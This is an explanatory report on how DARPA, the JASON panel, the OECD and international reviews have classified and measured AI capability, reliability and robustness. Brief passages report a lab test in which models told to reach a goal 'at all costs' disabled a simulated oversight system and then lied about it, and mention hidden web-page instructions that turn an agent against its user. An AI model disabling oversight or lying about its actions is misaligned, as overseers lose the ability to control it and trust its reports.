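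Researchers disagree about why prediction produces these abilities. According to the scaling hypothesis, models become more intelligent as they get bigger and train on more data. Its supporters argue that a program cannot keep getting better at predicting text about the world without building some internal model of the world. If they are right, statistical learning can produce the explanatory models that DARPA had assigned to the third wave. Turek told CSIS in March 2024 that he did not know where the ceiling was. He doubted that the approach was guaranteed to reach human-level intelligence and said he had never been less certain about the right technical approach. The gains since then support the scaling hypothesis's claim about abilities, but they do not settle whether these programs build internal models of the world, because tests measure whether a program's answers are right and not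 how it reached them.

### Why a fluent explanation is not enough

Defenders of DARPA's scheme can reply that explanation and reliability are still missing, and DARPA's recent work supports them. A current model will readily mention ears, paws and fur when asked why a picture shows a cat, which is the answer Launchbury wanted. But Allen pointed out to Turek that a model's explanation often bears no resemblance to what produced its answer. Turek noted that people also make up reasons after the fact, and that DARPA wants more from machines than people can provide.

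Researchers can test the cat explanation by removing the ears from the picture. If the model's answer never changes, the ears were not the reason, even if the model's explanation cited them. Researchers can make a similar check inside a network by altering one component and seeing how the output changes. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a research plan written with guidance from the National Science Foundation and CAISI, asks universities to turn such causal checks into tools that work on large models. Many existing methods show only that a feature was correlated with a decision. The plan also warns that automatic explanations could be "fluent but unfaithful" and lead people to trust a system too much.

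Reliability has become harder to judge as models take on longer tasks. The captioning program made its mistake in one step, where anyone could see it. An agent may make an error early in a task and fail only many steps later, so DARPA is asking researchers for ways to trace such failures to their causes. Its planners also want models that detect when a task is beyond their ability and stop to ask for help. This would partly answer Launchbury's complaint, because it would warn users about the individual case.

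So the reply is right, but it supports only part of what the original scheme claimed. Launchbury expected abstraction and explanation to arrive together, because a single explanatory model would supply both. Instead, models gained much of the abstraction and reasoning, while people's understanding of them lagged behind. This may be a worse position for a defence agency than the one he described, because people are more tempted to use a capable system that nobody understands than a weak one.

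### Methods, abilities or periods?

Much of the confusion about where language models belong arises because DARPA's three waves mix different kinds of category. The first two, "handcrafted knowledge" and "statistical learning", are methods, while the third, "contextual adaptation", is an ability that nobody had settled on a method for producing. The word "wave" also suggests a period, and a slide from DARPA (2018) refers to waves of research and development.

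The three waves overlap too much in time to be useful as periods. In DSIAC's *Algorithmic Warfare*, Highnam said that the theory behind second-wave technology dates from the 1970s and that the second wave was still incomplete, though he also named "explain" as the third. Interactive AI Magazine (2020) presented a special issue on DARPA's three waves, and the issue's main articles covered research fields, such as language technology and robotics, over several decades each.

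Sorting by ability also fails. Prabhakar listed AlphaGo, the program that beat a human champion at Go in 2016, as an example of statistical learning with minimal reasoning. But AlphaGo chose its moves by looking ahead through possible continuations, which fits her own definition of reasoning as planning and deciding. It also combined trained networks with a search procedure people had designed, so it does not fit neatly under one method either.

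By 2023 Turek was describing the third wave as a combination of rules and statistics. This again defines the wave by its method, and the definition is oddly easy to meet, since a language model that calls a calculator or a proof checker already combines the two. In November 2024 DARPA listed such tools among industry's additions to its models, but did not call the result third-wave AI.

DARPA wanted to combine learned and rule-based systems more closely, an approach known as neuro-symbolic AI. DARPA (2022) argued that learned systems lack transparency and robustness, while rule-based systems allow firm assurances but cope badly with real-world uncertainty. Combining them might give the strengths of both. Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, from one such project, acknowledged that no convincing large-scale example had yet confirmed the claims.

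Forecasts based on this scheme depend on whether the waves are methods, abilities or periods. If they are methods, "second-wave systems cannot abstract" is a prediction about neural networks, and results on ARC-AGI-2 are strong evidence against it. If they are abilities, the claim is true by definition, because any system that learned to abstract would be reclassified as third-wave, so it can't be used to forecast anything. If they are periods, the claim implies that better systems will follow, but not when. A planner who heard Launchbury in 2017 could reasonably have concluded that abstraction would require a new kind of system, and would then have been badly surprised when models built on neural networks began to do it.

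DARPA's own staff have shown a better way to forecast. In 2023 they wrote down specific predictions about what industry would do with large models, and at the 2024 briefing they graded them. They had correctly predicted that models would combine text with images, audio and video. They marked themselves wrong for predicting that models would keep learning as new data arrived.

### DARPA's use of the waves since 2023

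DARPA has largely stopped using the scheme in its main accounts of AI. Turek did not use the labels in his long interview with CSIS in 2024. He said DARPA was putting some money into hybrid systems in case language models fell short, and giving some thought to what the military would need if they didn't. The AI part of the November 2024 briefing also left out the waves, though Fisher and Turek stated their doubts about scaling and told researchers not to fixate on large models.

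Marge's 2026 talk charts progress by the amount of computation used to train each model. On that chart, AlphaGo and GPT-5 are points on one rising trend. The current research plan sorts problems into interpretability, control and resistance to attack, and a system can have any of these problems however it was built. This change makes sense for a funder because nearly all the systems DARPA now worries about would fall into the second wave, so the label no longer helps anyone choose between projects.

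The wave terms are still in use in places. The 2024 briefing proposed "3rd-wave AI" for building and repairing secure software, and a later call for proposals uses the phrase for the same purpose, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry for enabling technologies in artificial intelligence*. In July 2025, Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War*, an industry analysis, still used the scheme to argue that the third wave had yet to appear fully. DARPA has marked AI Next, the 2018 campaign that made the third wave an official goal, as complete. But another DARPA page, *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security*, still states that the agency wants to "push beyond second-wave machine learning techniques".

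## What do official reviews mean by narrow, brittle and robust?

In June 2016 John Launchbury presented DARPA's view of AI to JASON, the panel of scientists that advises US agencies. The Pentagon's research chief had asked the panel how close anyone was to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Existing robots and vehicles worked well in structured settings but badly in uncertain ones, and Pentagon officials believed that robust machines would require general intelligence.

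In *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the JASON panel replied that it saw no sign of a revolution in AGI. It also thought that the way neural networks work makes them brittle, meaning that they fail abruptly under a small change. General-purpose models have since tested the Pentagon's belief, because they are far broader than anything JASON examined and are still brittle.

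### One task or any task

JASON described AI as work on specific tasks and AGI as a small research area within AI that aimed at general abilities. When officials asked whether researchers had made the breakthroughs needed for general intelligence, the panel answered "Generally speaking, no", because progress came one subject at a time. It advised the Pentagon to spend modestly on AGI and saw more promise in AI that helps people do their jobs. The Federation of American Scientists went further in its summary and suggested that sentient machines might always remain fiction.

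The White House made nearly the same distinction in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Narrow AI meant AI for specific uses such as translation or image recognition. General AI meant a hypothetical system at least as capable as a person across the full range of mental tasks, which officials thought was decades away.

These definitions leave a large gap between narrow AI and AI that can match a person at everything. A model that translates, writes code and summarises contracts but can't run a month-long project falls in that gap. MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2019) limited its study to narrow AI but defined "narrow" broadly enough to include abstracting and reasoning.

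JASON recognised that the standard for general intelligence shifts as machines improve. In 1997 the New York Times had suggested that beating a human Go champion would be a sign that AI was becoming as good as human intelligence. When AlphaGo did so in 2016, the panel saw no general intelligence in its combination of neural networks and search. As an example of what machines still could not do, JASON used a picture of an accordion player and asked whether another person in it would put money in the player's tip bag. It thought that a neural network with enough data on human behaviour might one day discuss the question plausibly, as today's general-purpose models can.

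The JASON panel also distinguished two meanings of "autonomy". People are autonomous because they choose their own goals. Engineers also call a machine autonomous when it follows a complicated set of rules in response to its sensors, which is closer to "automatic". The Navy's experimental X-47B jet could land on an aircraft carrier by itself, and a South Korean sentry robot could demand a password and shoot anyone who gave the wrong one. JASON wrote that such weapons were "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals.

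### The missing "ilities"

Engineers call the qualities a product needs beyond working in a demonstration "ilities". JASON's lists included reliability, maintainability, debug-ability, evolvability, verifiability, accountability and attackability. The people who run a system need to be able to repair it, trace its faults, adapt it to new jobs and check it against its requirements. They also need to know who is responsible when it fails and how easily an enemy could make it fail.

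The panel used computer scientist Mary Shaw's scheme, in which a technology begins as a craft, becomes a commercial product and finally becomes professional engineering based on science. The panel placed deep learning early in the commercial stage.

Missing "ilities" are a bigger problem for armed forces than for most companies. JASON observed that meeting 80% of a need may be enough for a commercial product, but many military users need the other 20% too. It imagined a convoy in which only the first truck has a driver and the rest follow automatically. Highway driving would be the easy part, but the designers would also have to plan for a traffic light that changes when half the convoy has passed, a flat tyre, or a wrong turn that forces the whole line to reverse.

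NIST later defined robustness and reliability in its AI Risk Management Framework (2023), using wording from an international standard. Robustness is a system's ability to maintain its performance in a variety of circumstances. Reliability is its ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions, so a claim of reliability means little unless the seller states the conditions.

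### Why JASON doubted that ordinary verification would work

With conventional software, engineers can read the code, work out what it should do and trace a fault to a particular line. JASON thought engineers could check the code that runs a neural network in the same way. But the network's answers also depend on millions or billions of learned weights, which depend on the training examples, their order and the training method. Two networks trained separately for the same job will have different weights and will probably disagree on unusual inputs, even if their average scores match.

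Engineers can't test every input either. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains 3 million brightness values. If each value has 256 possible levels, the number of possible images has more than 7 million digits, and nobody can specify exactly which of those images a camera might record.

In JASON's panda example, the program labelled the original picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence and the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. A rule that sent every answer below 90% confidence to a person for review would have flagged the right answer and accepted the wrong one. The panel concluded that such pockets of error will always exist in a space with millions of dimensions. One picture can't prove that, but DARPA considered the problem serious enough to fund later programmes on defending models against such attacks.

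Updates make verification harder. JASON expected most models to need periodic retraining, which changes the weights, so earlier test results no longer fully apply. A new version might recognise more vehicles overall but miss a type that the old version always caught.

The panel suggested using a neural network as one component of a larger system, with other components supervising it. It also wanted military requirements to include error rates, and testers to look for weaknesses outside the expected conditions. Average accuracy counts all errors equally, even though mistaking a rock for a tank wastes ammunition and mistaking an ambulance for a tank kills people.

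### Why 99% accuracy can mean 37% success

Average accuracy also doesn't show how errors compound over a long task. An agent that gets 99% of steps right, makes independent errors and never fixes them completes a 100-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). To succeed 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right, or keep the same error rate but notice and fix nine out of ten errors.

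In practice, errors often cluster. A second agent might make no mistakes on nine jobs out of ten but get 10% of the steps wrong on the tenth, which involves an unfamiliar website. Its average is also 99% per step, but it completes 90% of its jobs. An employer would much prefer the second agent, especially after learning not to use it on that website. Averages don't show this difference, so they can't refute Launchbury's complaint that statistical systems are "individually unreliable". This is also why the OECD considers consistency when it rates AI abilities.

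Time horizons show the same problem in measured results. METR, an American nonprofit that tests frontier models, compares a model's success on each task with the time a skilled person needs. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, testers run each model about eight times per task and fit a logistic curve to the results. The curve can be written as:

*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

Here *P* is the chance of success, *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

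METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for 50% success. Its horizon for 80% success was 3 hours 6 minutes, according to Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon*, a secondary report. Asking for four successes in five instead of one in two therefore cuts the length of task by about four-fifths. If *h* is exactly 16 hours, *k* is about 0.84, and the curve gives the lengths for stricter standards:

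| Success rate | Length of task for a skilled person | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | At least 16 hours | METR's measurement |
| 80% | About 3 hours | METR's measurement, via Blockchain.News |
| 95% | About 30 minutes | Calculated from the curve |
| 99% | About 4 minutes | Calculated from the curve |

The figures in the last two rows are rough, because a few badly designed tasks could distort that end of the curve, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Even so, a user who needs 99% success can't rely on the headline figure.

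The curve also suggests that the model's failures cluster in particular tasks, including some short ones, as they do for the second agent in the example. If the model instead ran a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each hour of human work, a 16-hour horizon at 50% would imply a horizon of about 5 hours at 80%. The reported figure is about 3 hours.

### What the National Academies found

*Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (National Academies, 2023) concludes that the US Air Force's existing test procedures do not carry over directly to AI. The Air Force had tested aircraft for 70 years but had little practice with AI. Its test leaders told the National Academies committee that it had not yet bought any modern AI through the standard process for major programmes, except possibly in classified work. By April 2021 it had funded 80 AI projects, of which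 74 were research and development.

The committee sorted AI by how closely it works with people. A route planner is a single element of a larger system, and testers can prove its algorithm correct. A neural network that detects targets is also a single element, but it has different weaknesses. A logistics system combines several elements and is harder to test. A pilot and aircraft that can complete a mission only together are the hardest to test, because testers must also examine misunderstandings between them. A chatbot can make these misunderstandings worse by leading people to expect a teammate when the system behind it can't act as one.

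The committee gave no single answer to how much testing is enough. It thought the answer depended on factors such as the urgency of the need and the risks involved, and it expected users to compare an AI system with whatever that system replaced. It left AGI out of its study.

In one DARPA contest, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. That result shows great skill under fixed conditions but doesn't measure robustness. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second. On a slightly altered track, however, human champions easily beat drones trained this way, because the training did not carry over.

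The drone clearly shows the link between narrow training and brittleness that had worried the Pentagon. For now, engineers often respond by giving the program a smaller job. The committee found that in robotic surgery they mainly use machine learning for one part of an operation, such as identifying organs or tracking instruments. This resembles JASON's advice to treat a neural network as a component.

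### From narrow to uneven

General-purpose models can do too many things to be called "narrow", so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls their abilities "jagged", meaning that they did very well at some hard tasks and failed at some easy ones. More than 100 independent experts wrote the report from evidence published before December 2025. Models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score, but could become much less accurate when a maths problem included irrelevant information. They often miscounted the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement could stop an agent from completing its task. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday American culture but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture.

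These results are evidence against the Pentagon's belief that making AI more general would make it more robust. A broad model is trained on many more situations than a racing drone, which helps, but it also has to handle many more in use.

The report defines reliability more broadly than NIST does, as the extent to which a system works as its developer or user intended. Its examples of unreliability include misclassifying an image when the lighting changes, which NIST would treat as a lack of robustness. It discusses deliberate attacks separately, such as instructions hidden on a web page that turn an agent against its user. Two assessors using these different definitions can therefore observe the same failures and rate a system's reliability differently.

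The review also listed things that most experts agreed AI could not do: complete multi-day projects alone, do useful housework, very reliably avoid false statements, solve maths and science problems that need new insight, and perform as well in languages with little presence online as in English.

The item on maths soon became outdated. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026), OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI cautions that results without such proofs may contain errors. Even so, it is hard to argue that AI can't produce new mathematics.

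The reported time horizons for late 2025 were just over two hours at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Within months, Claude Mythos Preview raised both about sevenfold, although the comparison is rough because METR revised its tasks in between. The 50% horizon remained about five times as long as the 80% horizon, so the gap between the tasks models sometimes completed and those they usually completed was proportionally as wide as before. Models still became more reliable on tasks of a fixed length. Based on the curve above, Mythos Preview would complete a 25-minute task about 96% of the time, compared with 80% for the best models of late 2025.

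### Four paths to 2030

The review used four OECD scenarios to show how far AI might progress by 2030. It treated all four as plausible and found little agreement among experts about which was most likely.

| Scenario | AI in 2030 | Historical parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Quickly does many tasks that take people hours, but still invents facts and needs substantial help | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster after about 1960 |
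| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct mistakes, but struggles to learn new skills | Antibiotics, with fewer discoveries after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people at mental work, but mostly lags in physical work | DNA sequencing, which improved ever faster from 2000 to 2020 |

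An agency can use these scenarios to test a plan, for example by asking whether a ten-year contract for translation software would still make sense in each one. They cover too wide a range to be useful as a forecast.

Evidence from 2026 has made the first scenario less likely, because it assumed that progress would level off after 2025. The writers also projected that, if horizons kept doubling every seven months, AI would complete tasks of several hours by 2027 at 80% success and tasks of several days by 2030. Mythos Preview passed three hours in May 2026, which Blockchain.News says matched the median forecast for the end of that year. Progress could still level off later. The writers warned that 80% success is probably too low for many professional uses, so longer horizons alone would not make AI ready for them.

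### Which of JASON's claims have lasted?

JASON's claim that AI advanced one subject at a time was accurate in January 2017 but misleading about the future. The panel described next-word prediction, the method that later changed this, and noted that a network trained this way could translate a sentence or answer questions about it. But the panel listed dependence on large labelled datasets as a main limit of neural networks and did not consider what next-word prediction might produce on a much larger scale. Five months later, Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind most of today's general-purpose models.

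The advice to spend modestly on AGI has held up better than the reasoning behind it. Private companies paid for most of the work that led to general-purpose models, and a small Pentagon programme would probably have added little. JASON also noticed that only large organisations with enough data and computing power could do the most advanced research. This is even more true now that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

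JASON contradicted itself on self-driving vehicles. Its summary said that policy limited them more than technology did, but a later chapter described performance as "only now becoming acceptable in benign environments", stressed how many slightly unusual situations a car has to handle, and predicted at least a decade of hard work on military ground vehicles. The later chapter was right, as companies needed years more to handle unusual situations before they could offer driverless rides in some cities. Policy may matter more now. Experts surveyed for the 2026 report expected deployment to remain limited in 2030, citing regulation, cultural resistance and infrastructure.

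The statement that existing weapons were not a step towards general intelligence also holds, since general-purpose models grew out of work on language, not drones or sentry robots. But JASON's two meanings of autonomy don't cover today's agents. The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the steps, which may include some the user didn't want. In one laboratory test, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models switched off a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. These models hadn't chosen the goal, but they weren't following fixed rules either.

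JASON came closest to being right about the "ilities", such as reliability and evolvability. Nine years later, the international experts found that techniques for improving reliability reduced failures, but that none could ensure the reliability critical uses require. Failures are more dangerous with agents, which can cause harm before anyone has checked their work. The clearest improvement is in evolvability, since a user can often give a general-purpose model a new job by writing a page of instructions. Verification has not kept up, and each new job brings inputs on which nobody has tested the model.

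## How does the OECD compare AI with human abilities?

In June 2025 the OECD published nine scales that compare AI with human abilities, from language to handling objects. The organisation has tested 15-year-olds for 25 years through PISA, its international student assessment. The team behind the scales hopes they will lead to what its launch post, *From PISA to AI*, calls "a PISA for AI".

Each scale has five levels. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as searching the web for a keyword. At level 5, AI can reproduce every aspect of the human ability. The ratings in *Introducing the OECD AI Capability Indicators* (2025) describe the best systems of November 2024, as the OECD and its experts judged them:

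| Ability | Rating | Typical system at that level | What kept AI from the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT | Weak reasoning, invented facts |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o; Sony's robot dog AIBO | GPT-4o has no body or sense of identity; AIBO solves only basic problems |
| Problem solving | 2 | Programs that plan deliveries or check designs | Language models too brittle for level 3 |
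| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, a game-playing program | No intentions or judgement of its own work |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models | Trouble judging what they know |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | Language models | No steady learning from experience |
| Vision | 3 | Specialised vision systems | Large changes in lighting or objects |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factories | Cluttered, changing surroundings |
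| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots, industrial automation | Tasks with many steps, work with people |

Each rating is for the best system of any kind, so the column combines ratings of different systems. The 3 for creativity is for AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. The OECD rated language models at 2 for creativity, and the launch post rated them at 1 for problem solving. Anyone who reads the column as a profile of ChatGPT will overrate it by one level on both scales.

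Every rating is a 2 or a 3 because the experts put what AI had already achieved at the bottom of each scale and what remained at the top, which placed current systems near the middle. As with technology readiness levels, the steps aren't a uniform size, so a 3 for vision and a 2 for manipulation don't show how much closer AI is to human ability in vision than in manipulation.

### Why abilities and not work tasks?

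Economists who study automation once asked which occupations a technology would affect, but now usually ask which tasks within an occupation it would affect. The OECD considers this a major advance in labour economics but a poor way to describe AI. A modern economy contains thousands of tasks, too many for an official to follow, and most tasks combine several abilities that AI may have to very different degrees. A teacher, for example, needs language to explain fractions and social perception to notice when students have stopped listening. Human abilities also change little over time, so a scale based on them should remain usable as AI improves.

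The OECD's approach works less well if AI's abilities aren't correlated in the way human ones are. A student who does well on a maths test can usually handle similar problems elsewhere, but AI performance is uneven even within one ability. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) notes that leading systems are excellent at retrieving large amounts of information but mostly can't keep learning. A single rating for knowledge, learning and memory hides that difference.

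Task-based tests can also provide information that ability ratings can't. Hobbs and colleagues cite a test that used computer-based tasks from 44 occupations. Expert graders judged the leading AI system's work equal to or better than a person's in 47.6% of comparisons. A manager can learn more about those tasks from this result than from a language rating of 3, though the tasks were precisely specified and much real work isn't.

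### How the experts built the scales

The work took five years. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists developed the scales, and the OECD credits 32 experts with writing the chapters of the technical report. In late 2024 another 25 researchers reviewed the work, some reading the whole framework and others only the scale in their own field.

For each ability, the OECD identified what makes tasks harder for AI. In vision, for example, tasks get harder as the objects vary more and the background changes more. The OECD then described five levels that differ in kind, so a system can't move up just by doing the same thing faster. It linked the levels to evidence from benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems. Where no good test existed, as was common at the upper levels, it relied on expert judgement.

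The quality of the evidence behind the OECD's ratings varies a great deal. Language and creativity both received a 3, but the rating for language has much better support. Language has thousands of tests, and the OECD sampled half of the roughly 40 types of task that researchers use to organise the field. Creativity has no comprehensive benchmark, so the OECD rated it mainly from examples.

The OECD rates AI at a given level of an ability only if it performs robustly and reliably at that level, so one impressive demonstration is not enough. The OECD's chapter on method requires AI to have all aspects of the ability up to that level, but its chapter on ratings requires only most of them. Language models received a 3 for language under the looser rule, although they reasoned badly, invented facts and couldn't learn as they went. The stricter rule would have left them at 2.

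Neither version gives a success rate or a number of trials, so two experts can agree on every test result and still disagree about the level.

The scales also depend on the assumption that a system at one level has mastered the levels below it, a structure psychologists call a Guttman scale. For example, a child who can do long division can nearly always subtract. Language models did not fit this pattern in problem solving. They could accept a problem in everyday language, which is a level 3 skill, but the experts thought the kinds of problem the models could handle were closer to level 1.

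### The problem-solving scale, level by level

Kenneth Forbus and Patrick Kyllonen wrote the problem-solving scale, one of nine that the OECD publishes. They considered the type of solution a problem needs, the range of alternatives to weigh, the expert knowledge involved, and the work of turning a situation into a model a solver can use. The type of solution and the range of alternatives mattered most in the early decades of AI. Most of the remaining difficulty lies in expert knowledge and building the model.

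A water supply can illustrate the levels, though the example is not the OECD's. At level 1, someone has already put the problem into precise terms, such as equations or a list of constraints. The system calculates when a tank will be empty from its volume and the rate at which it drains.

To reach level 2, a system must combine calculation with reasoning about space and time, and predict how a situation could develop. The problem is still stated in the standard terms of its field. For example, an engineer might describe two connected tanks and a valve, and the system would work out that the lower tank will overflow if the valve sticks open.

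At level 3, the system has to translate an everyday description into a structured problem. For example, if a tenant complains that the shower goes cold whenever the neighbours do their laundry, the system works out the likely cause. It must also reason about what people believe and intend, and about ethical questions when someone describes the situation directly.

At level 4, the system must identify the problem itself in a complicated social setting, decide how to tackle it and learn from earlier cases. For example, at a residents' meeting where people complain about noise, high bills and damp walls, it would have to realise that a hidden leak could explain both the bills and the damp.

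Level 5, which the OECD calls aspirational, covers unstructured problems that cross several fields and affect one another. Suppose a town's reservoir is running low while farmers and householders argue over who should use less. An AI system would need to know engineering and law, be tactful, notice when a solution for one group harmed the other, and build long-term relationships with the people involved.

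A system moves up the scale mainly by taking over more of the finding and framing of problems. How hard a problem is to solve once it has been framed matters much less. For example, a child's word problem about sharing apples is closer to level 3 than an algebra problem written in precise notation is, even one that professors have failed to solve for years.

The OECD's rating of 2 is for symbolic systems, which follow explicit logical rules. They include logistics planners and model checkers, which search a design for states it should never reach. These programs outperform people at such jobs. But the description of level 1 seems to fit them better than that of level 2, because it mentions logical constraints, planning and scheduling.

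### Is the problem-solving rating out of date?

The clearest later evidence comes from FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's benchmark of research-level mathematics. When it launched in July 2025, eight months after the OECD settled its ratings, the best AI score was about 5% on 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

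The scores come from different sets of problems, so they are not strictly comparable. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. But these errors explain little of the rise, because even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a perfect solver would have scored 58%, far above 5%.

The OECD's rating of language models may be outdated. The experts withheld a higher rating because the models invented facts, which made them brittle. One false step usually ruins a long mathematical argument, so a model that solved 42 of 43 problems requiring such arguments is very unlikely to make errors as easily as the models of 2024 did. The OECD also left some newer reasoning models unrated, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, and promised to cover them in the next edition.

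The OECD's analysts have linked better mathematics to a higher rating for problem solving. In their scenario of slowing progress, systems can do "researcher-level structured reasoning" by mid-2030, and the problem-solving rating reaches 3. In a variant of the stalling scenario, gains in mathematics and coding don't carry over to other work, but Hobbs and colleagues still rate problem solving at 3. By that standard, mathematics alone would justify raising the rating now.

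The argument for leaving the rating unchanged is that a test score does not satisfy the reliability rule. Forty-three problems are too few to establish high reliability. If they were a random sample of similar problems, 42 successes would be consistent with a true success rate as low as 88% (95% confidence interval). To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 1% of the time, a tester would need about 299 successes in a row, because 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. FrontierMath problems also have definite answers and include the information needed to solve them, which is usually not true when a manager asks why sales have fallen.

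This second argument would be stronger if the OECD had applied its rule consistently. It kept language models below level 3 in problem solving because they invent facts, but it did not do so in language. The OECD does not defend this difference, though it could reasonably argue that a false detail does more damage to a proof than to an essay.

The rating of 1 for language models is clearly out of date, because they now solve very hard problems stated in a field's own terms, as level 2 describes. A 3 is also easy to defend, because even in 2024 the experts accepted that language models could work from everyday descriptions. Their main objection was brittleness, which has become much less serious in mathematics. FrontierMath doesn't support a 4, because even a perfect score on written problems wouldn't show that a model could sit through a residents' meeting and find the leak.

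### The limitations the OECD admits

The OECD acknowledges that many researchers may disagree with its ratings or with how it divided the levels. It wants to cover more abilities, deal with overlaps between scales and account for groups of AI systems that work together. The technical report includes a draft scale for consciousness, which the OECD left out of the published set.

The experts also disagreed about how hard it would be to stop models from inventing facts. On the knowledge scale, models stop doing so only at level 5. Critical thinking also appears at level 5 on the language scale, but on the metacognition scale, systems begin to evaluate their knowledge critically at level 3. The same improvement could therefore count as a modest step on one scale and full human equivalence on another.

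A more basic problem is that the scales don't always compare AI with the same people. Some use an average person and others an expert. "Human level" in creativity could mean being able to make up a bedtime story, as an ordinary adult can, or to write a celebrated novel.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) proposes defining each level by the share of people who can succeed at it. Nearly everyone succeeds at level 0. At level *L*, the share is about

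*p* = 1 / *B*^*L*

where *B* is a number that the researchers estimate from human test results. If *B* were 10, one person in 100 would succeed at level 2 and one in 100,000 at level 5. The researchers calibrated 18 dimensions of capability and knowledge in this way, and they admit that their sample of people was biased, as all such samples are.

*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) uses a similar scale from 0 to 5 to rate how much of each ability a test question demands, so an assessor can compare the demand directly with a system's estimated ability. But the scale's levels began as intuitive guesses about how many people would meet them. Levels are also not assumed to be equal across abilities, so a 4 for working memory may not equal a 4 for understanding other minds.

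These scales make "human level" much clearer, but they don't measure how hard something is for a machine. Any computer can instantly multiply two ten-digit numbers, which very few people can do in their heads, while robots still find it hard to clear a dinner table, which nearly everyone can do. The OECD ordered its levels by how difficult they are for AI, so they are better for tracking what engineers have yet to achieve.

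### What has happened to the 2026 plans?

The OECD planned to publish its first update at the beginning of 2026. It also planned a monthly survey of experts, modelled on a University of Chicago panel of economists, to cover abilities that public benchmarks miss. Other experts would study research plans to find where AI might be close to a breakthrough, and a workshop would discuss new tests for the OECD to start developing in 2027.

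In the OECD's *Call for evidence, connections and collaboration opportunities*, from early 2026, the team was still asking outsiders for evidence and describing the scales as a beta version. By June, its project page, the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills*, featured a new measure for comparing AI with occupations but no updated ratings, expert survey or analysis of breakthroughs. The November 2024 ratings therefore seem to be the latest, although AI has changed greatly since then.

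The scenario paper by Hobbs and colleagues comes closest to the planned work on breakthroughs. It is a working paper that does not represent the OECD's official views, and its scores for 2030 are hypothetical. If progress stalls, the ratings stay as they were in late 2024. Two other scenarios raise them:

| Ability | Late 2024 | 2030, if progress slows | 2030, if progress continues |
|---|---|---|---|
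| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The paper measures these changes "from 2025" but starts from the late-2024 ratings. In effect, it assumes that nothing changed during 2025, when AI earned a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

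The team has made more progress in applying the scales to jobs. *The OECD AI Exposure Measure* (OECD, 2026) compares the abilities each occupation requires with what AI can do and calculates the gap. The gap is smallest for routine information processing and administrative work, and largest for jobs that depend on judgement in context, understanding other people and taking responsibility. AI could affect an occupation with a small gap, but employers won't necessarily replace the people in it, because costs, regulation and social choices also matter.

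Errors in the ratings will also distort the gaps. If a job requires level 3 problem solving and the OECD rates AI at level 2, the job appears to be one level above AI's ability. If AI has in fact reached level 3, the gap has closed, and a government relying on the old rating may start retraining workers too late.

### Level 5 as a benchmark for general intelligence

The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for AGI. This would give officials something specific to check when a company says it has built AGI. The OECD contrasts its proposal with Google DeepMind's definition of a superhuman system, one that "outperforms 100% of humans" at every task, which nobody could test in practice.

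But the current ratings combine the strengths of different systems. A chatbot, a game-playing program and a warehouse robot might each reach level 5 on a few scales without any of them being generally intelligent. The benchmark makes sense only if one system has to reach level 5 on every scale. To find out whether one does, the OECD would have to rate systems individually. It would also need tests for the upper levels, many of which currently depend on expert estimates.

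The benchmark also requires more than most definitions of AGI, because it includes manipulation and robotic intelligence. JASON defined AGI in terms of intellectual tasks, and the OECD describes it as matching people's cognitive and social abilities. The AI in the fastest OECD scenario lags mainly in physical work, so it could do nearly any desk job without meeting the benchmark.

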